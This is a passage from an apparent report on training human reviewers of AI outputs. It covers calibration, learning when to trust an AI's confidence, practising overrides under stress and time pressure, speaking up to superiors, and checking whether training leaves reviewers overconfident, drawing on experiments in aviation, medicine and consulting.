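In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, α rose from .291 to .547. Ignoring β, which was small, a stated 95% corresponded to a true probability of about 70% at the start (2.94 × .291 is 0.86, the log-odds of 70%). By the end it corresponded to about 83%, so these people were still overconfident, but much less than before.

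A general shift towards caution could produce the whole change. A participant could learn nothing about cells and still raise her α from .291 to .547 by multiplying the log-odds of all her answers by 0.53. Cells she used to rate at 95% would now get 83%, and 70% of them would still be blasts. Her ranking of the cells from least to most suspicious would not change.

Hegeman and colleagues checked for this by mathematically correcting everyone's over-extremity, which cancels any uniform shift, and looking for any remaining improvement. They found only a slight one, with no obvious difference between the groups. This check was exploratory and relied on comparing curves by eye, but it agrees with the results for resolution and accuracy. Participants seem to have picked up the AI's general level of certainty without learning which cells warranted more certainty.

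### Learning from a confident AI

People who copy an AI's confidence can become overconfident, even when the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

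Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and had not fully moved back in the last 40 predictions. Participants' role made no significant difference. Those who only watched the AI decide shifted as much as those who took its advice and made the final decision.

During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its 80% confidence took them further from their own accuracy. At the start, more accurate participants had been slightly more confident, but that relationship disappeared. Telling people after each prediction whether it was right weakened the drift, so this feedback may have some protective value even if it does little to teach calibration.

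Every participant in this experiment worked with the AI, so some of the drift may have come from practice. Hegeman and colleagues' design avoids this problem because their groups differed only in how the AI's predictions were displayed. They did not find that the confident display made novices worse, perhaps because those novices were already about as extreme as they could be.

A trainer could use cautious displays with overconfident staff. Hegeman and colleagues stress that trainers who do this should say so openly and keep the AI's accurate probabilities available. The same display might be a bad choice at work, where a reviewer needs to know how likely a particular output is to be right.

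### Feedback on one's own confidence

Ma, Wang and colleagues, in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), used the same income task to compare three ways of calibrating people. They tested them on 241 people working without AI:

- Some participants had to name details of the profile that pointed to the opposite answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong, before stating their confidence.
- Others could bet up to ten coins on each prediction.
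- Others first made 20 practice predictions with feedback. After each one they learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

All three methods improved accuracy compared with a control group, but only arguing the opposite and the feedback session reduced calibration error. Arguing the opposite was also more tiring. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people in the two groups whose calibration improved, so a trainer can't identify who needs the course by asking people whether their confidence is appropriate.

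In another experiment with 117 people, some completed the feedback session before working with an AI that was 75% accurate and displayed its confidence. Those who did were better calibrated than the others and made fewer mistakes when the AI was right. But they did not make significantly fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong, and those mistakes matter most for catching failures.

Much of the benefit may have come from learning the task. The feedback group had seen 20 more profiles with the right answers, and its members were already 78% accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Ma and colleagues found no significant improvement in how often members who initially disagreed with the AI ended up with the right answer. A fairer control group would have practised on the same 20 profiles without the information about confidence.

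### A tutorial for people who overrate themselves

People who overrate their own answers may reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions in two sets of six. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right.

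Between the sets, half the participants received a tutorial of four questions, two of which the AI got wrong. When they answered incorrectly, they read why their answer was wrong and why the correct one was right. The others answered the same four questions without feedback.

Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then received the tutorial, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their use of the AI's advice changed in opposite directions:

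| | Overestimated their first score | Underestimated their first score |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46% before, 51% after | 73% before, 55% after |
| Correct after first disagreeing with the AI | 27% before, 41% after | 68% before, 44% after |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 29% before, 52% after | 72% before, 30% after |

The losses among underestimators were statistically significant, but the gains among overestimators were not, under a threshold that was stricter than usual because the study tested several hypotheses. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have persuaded underestimators that they were better than the AI, or put them off the AI by showing its mistakes.

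Luck could produce much the same table. Someone who guesses well on six questions will tend to score higher than she expects, so she counts as an underestimator, and her next score will probably be lower with or without a tutorial. The reverse happens to someone who guesses badly. Leaving out everyone who estimated their first score correctly also makes the average misjudgement likely to shrink on the second set. He and colleagues did not report how these groups compared with similar people who had no tutorial, which is the comparison needed to separate luck from learning. They did compare everyone randomly assigned to the tutorial with everyone who wasn't, and found no significant difference in accuracy or in use of the AI.

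The experiment is therefore equally weak evidence that the tutorial helps overconfident people and that it harms underconfident ones. Measuring trainees' self-assessment with far more than six questions would still be prudent before giving them all a tutorial meant to lower their confidence.

### Correcting the AI's stated confidence

A reviewer can also learn how much to trust an AI's confidence. The earlier experiment with city photographs showed that people seldom notice that an AI is overconfident when nobody tells them which of its answers are right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) told 200 people which of an AI's answers were right.

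In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned the answer immediately. The colours were equally common and the AI was right half the time, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

| The AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, first ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
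|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when it was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten rounds they accepted 19%, while still accepting 92% of its right ones. They had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, whereas participants in the blood-cell experiment had become more cautious in general.

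Li and Steyvers explain the learning with the same kind of line that defines α. A person's estimate of the AI's accuracy, in log-odds, is b + w × the log-odds of the AI's stated confidence, where b is her basic trust in the AI and w is how much weight she gives to its confidence. After each round she adjusts both in proportion to how surprised she was. People working with the overconfident AI ended up with less basic trust but paid more attention to differences in its confidence, which was sensible because those differences were informative.

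The AI's confidence scores were unusually informative, and someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Training can't make people that accurate when the scores hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, as happened with GPT-5-mini on the deception tasks described earlier. Participants also couldn't check the dots themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how people combine an AI's confidence with evidence of their own.

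The reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Even in the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people in that group were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

### When the cases change

A reviewer's calibration can fail when the AI's error rate changes, even if she is as skilled as before. Suppose she practises on cases where 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, and a certain oddity is four times as likely in a wrong output as in a right one. When she sees it, she correctly estimates a 17% chance of error. Then a new type of patient arrives, and the AI gets 40% of those cases wrong. The oddity is still four times as likely in a wrong output, but it now means a 73% chance of error. Unless she realises that these patients are different, she will still estimate 17%.

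The same applies to what a reviewer has learned about the AI's confidence. If the AI has been right 95% of the time when it said it was "95% sure" in the cases she has checked, she has good reason to believe it on the next case, even if it is now confidently wrong. Many people in the reversed-confidence group failed to unlearn an old assumption even with 50 rounds of immediate feedback. A reviewer may see only a few unfamiliar cases and never find out how they turned out.

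Ma and colleagues found that when people who had completed the feedback session disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever was more confident. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether its answer was right, and increased them when it was not. However, this is only indirect evidence about confident failures. If the AI's advice had the same mix as in their first study, its confidence was misleading on 7 of the 20 cases. It was right but unsure in six of those and confidently wrong in only one.

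A general habit of caution might carry over to unfamiliar cases better than a precise sense of the odds. If a reviewer is right only 60% of the time on unfamiliar cases, lowering her stated confidence from 95% to 83% would leave her overconfident, but less so. However, she would be just as cautious on familiar cases, where her caution could lead to needless overrides.

The most direct evidence on whether this training transfers comes from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who tested their trainees on other probability tasks after the course. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. None of those tasks involved AI outputs, and the more recent experiments in this section tested people only on the kind of case they had practised. A good calibration score on familiar cases is therefore little reason to trust a reviewer's confidence on unfamiliar ones.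 To measure calibration on unfamiliar cases, a trainer has to include some in the test and score them separately.

Ma and colleagues propose teaching people where an AI tends to fail, so that they know when to discount its confidence. Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, which gives the proposal some support. Such teaching, like practice on known failures, works only for limits that somebody has already found.

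## Practising the override under stress

A reviewer may recognise a failure, judge her confidence well and still not act. In Henderson, after Adam Hart noticed the catheter, he also had to reject the protocol and refuse a superior's instruction. His refusal did not improve the patient's blood pressure, so somebody had to find another treatment.

An override therefore has four steps: noticing that something is wrong, deciding to reject the output, taking over, and coping with what follows. Time pressure, fear, fatigue and deference can interfere with each step. The table gives examples for a nurse, some of which follow from the research below, while others are plausible guesses.

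| | Time pressure | Fear | Fatigue | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She skips the patient's chart | An alarm draws her attention away from the patient | Her attention lapses | She assumes a senior colleague has checked |
| Deciding | She considers only one explanation | Worry makes it hard to compare options | She settles for the first adequate answer | She gives a superior's view more weight than the evidence |
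| Taking over | She can't work out an alternative in time | She falls back on a well-practised response | She does the task by hand more slowly | She hints at the problem or says nothing |
| Coping afterwards | Other patients wait | She dwells on the first problem and misses a second | She neglects her other tasks | After a needless override, she keeps quiet next time |

In many of the experiments described so far, participants accepted or rejected an answer and then moved on to the next case. They practised noticing and deciding, but got little practice at the other two steps.

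### Why stress favours habits

A hard task doesn't always make people perform worse, and may sharpen their focus. In *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) use "stress" only for what happens when a situation threatens people, physically or socially, and they doubt that they can manage it. The resulting anxiety disrupts their attention and their working memory, the small amount of information they can hold in mind and use at once. Alarms and frightening sights distract them more easily, and anxious thoughts take up working memory they need for reasoning. Because social threats count, a nurse who fears looking foolish in front of her superior could have the same trouble as a pilot in danger, though perhaps less severely.

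Well-practised actions need little attention or working memory, so they should hold up better under stress. Dismukes and colleagues identified 212 errors by airline crews in 12 accidents. Only 10 were badly executed physical actions, while 50 involved misunderstanding or misjudging the situation. Another 36 came from poor management of competing tasks, 36 from forgetting a required action, and 30 from poor communication.

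These counts fit the theory but can't establish it. The crews also faced heavy workloads and unfamiliar problems, which could cause the same errors without any anxiety. The counts also leave out everything the crews did correctly, so they don't give an error rate for each kind of task.

Psychologists have a more direct laboratory test for habits. A participant learns that one option usually brings chocolate and another brings fruit, then eats chocolate until she no longer wants any. If she is planning ahead, she should stop choosing the chocolate option. In some experiments, people who had just been through a stressful procedure kept choosing it more often than people who had not, although other experiments found a weaker effect or none.

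People can probably still perform a response under stress if they have rehearsed it until it is automatic, but that response may not suit a new failure. Airline pilots regularly practise the immediate response to an engine fire, and Dismukes and colleagues expect them to perform it fairly reliably. No drill can settle in advance where to land afterwards, because that depends on the weather, the remaining fuel and the aircraft's position. An overlearned response can also be dangerous, as the 2001 crash of American Airlines Flight 587 suggests.

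One compromise is to drill only the actions that suit many different failures, such as putting an AI's recommendation on hold and looking at independent evidence. The reviewer can then think about the diagnosis with more time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the delay. If the check settles whether the output is wrong, holding it is the cheapest option when

C_delay < p × C_miss and C_delay < (1 − p) × C_false.

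Suppose that a miss does 19 units of harm and a needless override does 1. At a 5% chance of error, accepting and overriding both have an expected harm of 0.95, so a hold is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that. At a 1% chance, accepting has an expected harm of only 0.19, so the delay would have to do much less harm. A hold is most useful when the reviewer is nearly indifferent between accepting and overriding, and least useful when waiting is itself dangerous, as it was for a woman with very low blood pressure.

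### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Rehearsing an emergency can give a false impression of readiness. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes how Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working airline pilots in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies appeared as they did in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in ways they had not practised.

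The pilots evidently knew what to do once they recognised the problem. Geven argues that predictable drills don't train this recognition, because trainees know what is coming and when. A drill in which a nurse is told "the next dose is wrong" has the same weakness, because she can practise correcting the error but not spotting it.

The summary gives no error counts for the unfamiliar versions, and the experiment didn't compare types of training. An experiment at Delft University of Technology compared different kinds. Twenty airline pilots practised in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each made 14 short flights in which an engine or the rudder failed.

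One group of ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and repeated the same situations. For the other group, the experimenters alternated the kinds of failure and varied the wind, the timing and often the side of the failure. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, although the experimenters explained each failure after it first appeared. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

In the main test, at a new airport, the right engine began to lose power as the aircraft sped up along the runway. The left engine faltered briefly during the climb, and the rudder later became much less effective. The pilots had practised managing uneven engine power, but not landing with this combination of faults.

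| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when slowing to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Share of the last stage spent using uneven power to steady the aircraft | 18% | 46% |

Four pilots whose practice had been predictable lost control completely. Three in that group responded to a loss of control by increasing the throttle. Adding power is a reasonable habit when an aircraft is flying too slowly, but here it made the uneven thrust harder to counteract.

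Another test used an unrelated failure, an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low. Pilots from the varied group who identified it took an average of 118 seconds, compared with 136 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The approximate 95% confidence interval was from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster for the varied group, so a useful benefit remains possible. Varied training clearly helped when the new situation depended on a principle the pilots had practised, which is a narrower benefit than readiness for any surprise.

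During practice, the pilots with varied training took longer to identify failures. A trainer who compared the two courses by performance on the last day of practice might have chosen the worse one. The groups were small. The tests also took place shortly after practice, so the experiment does not show how long the advantage lasts.

Trainers could apply the method to AI failures by changing the circumstances around a failure while keeping its cause. For example, if an AI summary omits a drug allergy, the allergy might appear in a referral letter in one exercise and in a handwritten note in another. Some exercises should contain no error, because if every exercise has one, trainees will expect it almost as much as if they had been told what it would be.

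### A routine for the first moments

Another approach is to rehearse a short routine for regaining composure. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one called COOL:

- **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe.** Say aloud what the main instruments show and what the aircraft is doing.
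- **Outline.** Form an explanation of the problem.
- **Lead.** Make a plan and carry it out.

Twenty-four airline pilots were assigned to two groups of 12, mostly at random. Both groups heard a ten-minute briefing about startle and surprise and flew five practice scenarios, but only one group learned the routine. Each pilot then faced four surprises in the simulator, including a shifting cargo load and a false stall warning.

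The pilots who had learned COOL met an average of 59.6% of the criteria for good decisions, such as allowing more distance for landing, compared with 34.4% for the other group. However, the COOL group met 54.6% of the criteria for immediate flying, such as stopping a dangerous roll, compared with 77.5% for the others. Both groups averaged 50% on identifying the cause of the problem.

The routine sometimes interfered with flying. When the cargo shifted and the nose rose sharply, five of the eight COOL pilots with usable recordings of the upset began calling out instrument readings before recovering. One took a deep breath and started the routine while the aircraft was stalling. Before the test, the experimenters had told these pilots that flying the aircraft always came first, and the pilots had agreed.

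The percentages count each criterion equally, so they don't show whether better decisions compensated for slower reactions. In an emergency that leaves the pilot only seconds, the immediate action matters more. Landman and colleagues also note that the pilots knew they were testing the routine, which may have made them too keen to use it. The pilots rated the routine as useful (overall median 4 out of 5) but reported no less anxiety than the other group.

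A simpler version in *Easy as ABC* has the steps Aviate, Breathe and Check, so flying comes first. Halldale's *First Look* reports that several pilots who used another "reset" method at work found it too long, and that pilots used its steps for taking physical distance and relaxing their muscles less than its other steps.

Someone supervising an AI system could follow the same order, first stopping any immediate harm, perhaps by pausing a payment, then taking a breath and looking at the evidence. Exercises should include cases where pausing would do harm, so that trainees also practise deciding when not to pause.

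### Building up the pressure

*Stress exposure training* combines practice at a task with practice at coping under pressure. It has three phases.

1. **Information.** Trainees learn which pressures to expect and how they may affect body and mind. Dismukes and colleagues suggest that this could make people less disconcerted by a pounding heart and more alert to lapses in their thinking. Otherwise, noticing the physical symptoms can add to their anxiety and distract them further.
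2. **Skill practice.** Trainees learn the task and some ways of coping, such as slow breathing or deliberately returning their attention to the next step. They do this in calm conditions because a beginner needs most of her attention for the task itself.
3. **Graded practice under stressors.** The trainer introduces pressure gradually and gives feedback after each exercise. The pressure should resemble the job's, but remain low enough at first for trainees to succeed.

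At the clinic where staff check AI-written summaries, graded practice might begin with two minutes per summary and no interruptions. Trainers could then shorten the time, add phone calls, and finally have a senior colleague insist that a wrong summary is fine. A trainee whose accuracy falls at one level would repeat it before moving on. A trainee who can't find the error in one minute even when calm may need more time.

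In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas changed either the stressor or the task after stress training, and the benefits persisted in both cases. This is encouraging for a trainer who can't predict the exact pressure a reviewer will face and worries that people learn to cope only with the pressure they practised. However, the study concerns coping with stress during a task and does not establish that reviewers will recognise an AI failure they have never seen.

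*Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight* describes another experiment, in which stress training carried over from a simulator to a real aircraft. Researchers randomly assigned 30 people with no flying experience to two groups, and both groups learned the same flying skills in a simulator. One group also practised coping techniques during a *cold pressor*, a standard procedure that causes discomfort with cold water. Everyone then performed a stressful task in a small aircraft, and the stress-trained group flew more smoothly.

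Cold water and a real flight are different stressors, so the result suggests that some of the coping skill transferred. But the control group had neither the cold water nor the coping techniques, so the comparison can't show which one helped. Flying smoothly is also a very different task from overruling a machine. *Stress effects on transfer from virtual environment flight training to stressful flight* (2009), a thesis describing three experiments, likewise reports better performance and lower physical stress responses in a simulator after stress training. One of its experiments also tested a new, real-world stressor and may be the same flight study, so the two sources should not count as independent confirmations.

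Dismukes and colleagues caution that research on stress management for pilots is very limited and involves novices doing a narrow range of tasks. Experienced staff might benefit less from such training because practice has already made much of their work automatic, or they might benefit more because they have the knowledge to solve an unfamiliar problem if they can stay calm enough to use it.

### Time pressure

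Time pressure can make people rely more on an AI because checking takes time, or because hurried people consider fewer alternatives. Training people to stay calm can't fix the first problem, because calm reviewers still need time to check. Suppose a careful check of an AI summary takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, but a clinic allows an average of one minute per summary. If staff check every second summary and accept the rest unread, they will catch only 40% of the errors.

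Better selection of which summaries to check might help. If software could identify the half of the summaries that contained 80% of the errors, checking only that half would catch 64% of all errors. Training could show staff how to use the software's warnings without assuming that every flagged summary is wrong. The clinic would need to decide whether missing the other 36% of errors was acceptable.

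Time pressure may also make bad advice more harmful. In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, alone and with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions sometimes led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did appear to increase the harm that bad advice did to the experts' performance.

Counting only how often people followed wrong advice would have missed that effect. For numerical outputs, an exercise should also record how far the trainee's final answer is from the right one. An estimate that moves from 20% to 25% after bad advice is a different problem from one that moves from 20% to 70%, even though both count as mistakes.

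### Tired people can be more careful

In an experiment with their simulated spacecraft, the Berlin researchers found that fatigue reduced over-reliance on the automated aid. After training and a warning to check the aid's diagnoses, 32 engineering students worked one session during the day and another early in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the day session first.

The aid was always right until near the end of the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 16 students who received this diagnosis during the day, 7 accepted it, compared with only 1 of the 16 who received it at night.

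The students also checked correct diagnoses more thoroughly at night. They opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and took 22.7 seconds rather than 19.6 to send their first repair order. With the aid's help, their first repair was correct for more than 98% of faults, with no significant difference between day and night. They were evidently not avoiding the wrong diagnosis by rejecting many correct ones.

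Because of this extra care, the students reported more effort at night and responded more slowly to an icon they also had to monitor. Those whose aid both diagnosed and repaired faults had particular trouble at night when it was switched off and they had to manage the faults themselves. Students whose aid only diagnosed faults had no more trouble with this at night than during the day.

The researchers suggest that tired students compensated because they knew they were at risk of making mistakes. The task may also have left them enough time to compensate, which a nurse at the end of a busy shift might not have. Each group's figure comes from only one wrong diagnosis per person. The finding doesn't justify keeping reviewers awake for 20 hours.

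A programme should not use one kind of stress as a substitute for all the others. A tired student with spare time can check more, while a hurried reviewer may have to check less. Dismukes and colleagues similarly criticise laboratory research for treating noise, heat, electric shocks and heavy workloads as if they all had the same effect. Reviewers should rehearse under the kinds of stress they face at work, such as short deadlines or having to contradict senior staff.

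### Speaking up

An override can require someone else's agreement. In aviation, *crew resource management* training teaches crews to share information, coordinate their work and challenge one another when necessary. But in the research that Dismukes and colleagues reviewed, teams under acute stress shared less information, overlooked social cues and often became confused about who was responsible for what.

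*Graded assertiveness* gives people a sequence of increasingly direct things to say. For the patient in Henderson, a nurse might practise these:

1. State the evidence: "She has a dialysis catheter."
2. State the concern: "I'm worried that her kidneys can't handle this much fluid."
3. Propose an action: "Let's ask the physician before we start."
4. Refuse: "I won't give the fluids until a physician has seen her."

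She can begin at the first level if there is time, or go straight to the fourth if somebody is about to start the infusion. The first statement is useful because it draws attention to the patient, whereas "I think the AI is wrong" could start an argument about the AI's general reliability. Practising the words aloud might also make them easier to recall under stress, though this is an inference from the research on habits.

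Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) noted in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* that people had often asked since 1979 whether such training works, and discussed the difficulties of evaluating it. A course could lead people to view speaking up more favourably without changing what they do in front of an angry superior. It could also get them to speak up more without improving their objections.

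The earlier example illustrates the trade-off. Out of 1,000 outputs, a reviewer correctly suspected 16 of the 20 wrong ones and needlessly suspected 98 right ones. Suppose she needs a colleague's agreement to override. If she mentions half of her suspicions, her colleagues will hear about 8 real errors and 49 false alarms. If training persuades her to mention 90%, they will hear about 14 real errors and 88 false alarms.

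The reviewer's ability to recognise errors has not changed, but the team may still benefit. A challenge is less disruptive than an override if it leads only to a quick check, so a reviewer should usually need less evidence to raise a doubt than to reject the output by herself. Her colleagues then need to respond to what she has found. If they accept every objection to avoid an argument, they will override correct outputs.

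The exercise should therefore include the person who receives the challenge. A trainer could have a charge nurse defend a wrong recommendation in some scenarios and a correct one in others. The junior nurse would practise raising the concern, and the charge nurse would practise asking for evidence before repeating the instruction. The trainer could give both nurses feedback on whether they checked the patient as well as how politely they disagreed.

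Authority is harder to teach in a classroom. The organisation has to specify who may pause an AI's action, who makes the final decision, and how to reach that person in time. If a nurse is allowed to refuse but expects to be punished for it, assertiveness training may make her more aware of the consequences and lead her to keep quiet. If only a physician can stop the action, the nurse's exercise should end with contacting the physician, because she has no power to override the AI at work.

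### Keeping the skill to take over

To take over, a person must also still be able to do the task. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in controlling the aircraft by hand and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

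The equivalent problem for an AI supervisor may be easy to overlook. A doctor who routinely edits AI-written diagnoses will still know how to write one, but may have less practice at deciding which possibilities to consider. Typing a diagnosis after reading the AI's answer wouldn't exercise that skill, so she needs some cases in which she reaches her own diagnosis before seeing any advice.

Such practice could repeat the first stage of the clinic's schedule, in which staff read records and list the important facts by themselves. Some of the practice should take place under realistic pressure, with a system that stops working halfway through a case. The reviewer then has to find out what the AI has already done and continue the work. If the AI has sent two of three instructions to a pharmacy, starting over could duplicate a prescription.

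People also need a fallback they can sustain. Suppose an AI helps one employee handle 60 cases an hour, but she can process only 20 by hand. If the AI fails for an hour and 60 cases still arrive, she will end up with a backlog of 40. The organisation can rehearse calling in help or postponing less urgent cases, but it can't expect manual practice to triple her speed.

### The missing combination

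None of the experiments described here trained people to recognise AI failures and then compared them with people without that training on a new kind of failure under deliberately induced stress. The Delft experiment on varied practice comes close in some ways, because its pilots faced a surprising combination of faults, but the faults were mechanical and the pilots didn't have to reject a plausible recommendation. In the Berlin sleep experiment, tired students did have to reject wrong advice from an automated aid, but they all received the same training.

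A programme that combines varied AI failures, gradual exposure to pressure and practice at speaking up is therefore an extrapolation from separate studies. The parts might support or interfere with one another. A calming routine improved pilots' decisions but worsened their immediate control, and adding a script for speaking up would give a reviewer more to remember in the same few seconds.

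## Checking whether training has made people overconfident

A course can make reviewers better at catching AI errors and still leave them too sure of themselves. Suppose the clinic tests its staff on 100 AI-written summaries, 20 of which contain an error. Before the course, the average reviewer expects to catch 12 of the 20 errors and catches 10. Afterwards, she expects to catch 17 and catches 12. Her catch rate has risen by 10 percentage points, but the gap between her expected and actual catch rates has grown from 10 points to 25.

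She should also predict how many of the 80 correct summaries she will override. A reviewer who overrides half of all the summaries might predict her catch rate perfectly without knowing how many correct ones she has overridden.

One test of this length is a poor measure of one person. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run will usually catch between 8 and 16 out of 20, so the clinic should look at the group's average. It should also compare trained staff with staff still waiting for the course, because taking a similar test twice might raise people's expectations even without training.

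Training could make people overconfident in at least three ways. They may mistake fluency with the tool for the ability to judge it, take a certificate as proof of skill, or assume that knowing about a bias makes them immune to it. Each would produce a different pattern in the data.

### Fluency with the tool

Someone who practises with a language model learns to write better prompts and gets usable answers sooner, but this may not help her tell a wrong answer from a right one. If she mistakes these skills for judgement, she will expect to catch a larger share of the model's errors as she gets faster, while the share she actually catches stays the same.

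Her confidence in individual outputs also helps show whether the course taught her to detect errors. If it did, she should feel surer about right outputs and less sure about wrong ones, whereas if she has only become more fluent, she will feel surer about both.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people explanations written by language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A course that taught staff to ask for fuller explanations could plausibly have the same effect.

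An experiment with management consultants shows part of the pattern. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 and 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Of these, 373 worked on a business problem designed to mislead the AI. They had to tell the head of a fictitious clothing company which of its three brands to invest in. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but details in a set of interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the material.

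Every consultant first solved a similar problem without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it. Good performance could improve a consultant's bonus.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
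| Persuasiveness and coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Most consultants could evidently solve the problem, since 84% did so without AI. Access to GPT-4 clearly reduced accuracy. The further drop in the overview group is less certain, because the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the overview's effect runs from a 1 percentage point increase in accuracy to a 22 point decrease.

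*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes a training session of about 30 minutes that mainly taught consultants to use GPT-4, not to detect its failures. The session covered good prompting, showed an example and let participants try GPT-4 on the problem they had just solved. The consultants also heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for this kind of work, saw one example of its reasoning going wrong, and were advised not to rely on it heavily.

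Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the session made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't measure confidence. The overview group spent about five minutes less on the problem than the group with GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference. They may have checked less because they felt sure of themselves, or they may have got answers from GPT-4 faster. Some may also have taken the session as a sign that their employer wanted them to use the tool. Asking each consultant how likely her recommendation was to be right would have helped separate these explanations.

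The persuasiveness scores came from graders who did not know the right answer. Among the 105 consultants who chose the wrong brand, those who had used GPT-4 wrote more persuasive recommendations than those who had not. The overview made no clear difference to how persuasive the wrong answers were. A manager reading the recommendations would therefore have had little reason to suspect that the AI users were more often wrong, whether or not they had received the overview.

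The other 385 consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. On this task, the overview group scored slightly higher than the group with GPT-4 alone, 5.86 out of 10 compared with 5.68. A firm that evaluated the overview only on that kind of work would have concluded that it helped.

The experiment included only one problem like the brand problem, and current models may well solve it. The results are still relevant because they show how people responded when a usually helpful tool gave a convincing wrong answer. However, d′ can't be calculated for the consultants, because the experiment had no matching version of the problem that GPT-4 got right.

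### Knowing about the bias

A reviewer who has learned about automation bias may conclude that it affects only other people. To check for this, a trainer can ask everyone to predict what share of errors they will catch and what share a typical classmate will catch. If the predictions were accurate, the two averages would match, because the classmates are the same people. If trainees expect on average to catch 85% of errors but expect a typical classmate to catch 65%, at least one of those averages must be wrong. If the gap is larger than among untrained staff, the lesson on bias may have contributed to it.

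A quiz on automation bias would provide more evidence. If people with high scores expect to catch more errors but don't catch more, they probably assume that knowing about the bias protects them from it.

The warning about GPT-4 did not protect the consultants who heard it, and the physicians followed planted errors even after a 20-hour AI course. These results show that knowledge can fail to protect people. They don't show that the participants expected it to protect them, because neither group was asked whether they considered themselves less vulnerable than other people.

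People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI seem more inclined to overrate their work with it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people solved logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. According to Koch, the experiments had 246 and 452 participants. In the first, people using a language model scored about 3 points above a baseline for the test but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

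People who perform badly normally overestimate themselves more, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. When people used AI, this effect weakened or disappeared, and those who considered themselves more AI literate were more overconfident. Most participants rarely asked the model more than one question per problem, so they may have had little evidence about whether its answer was sound.

This correlation does not show an effect of training, because Fernandes and colleagues did not teach some people about AI and compare them with others. People who rate themselves generously may report both high AI literacy and a high test score, without one causing the other. Participants also estimated how well they had done with AI, not how many of its errors they could catch.

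Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked at reliance on AI advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn compared people according to their "background" in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience:

- People with the least background were slightly averse to AI advice.
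- People with a little background tended to rely on it too much.
- The tendency levelled off among those with the most.

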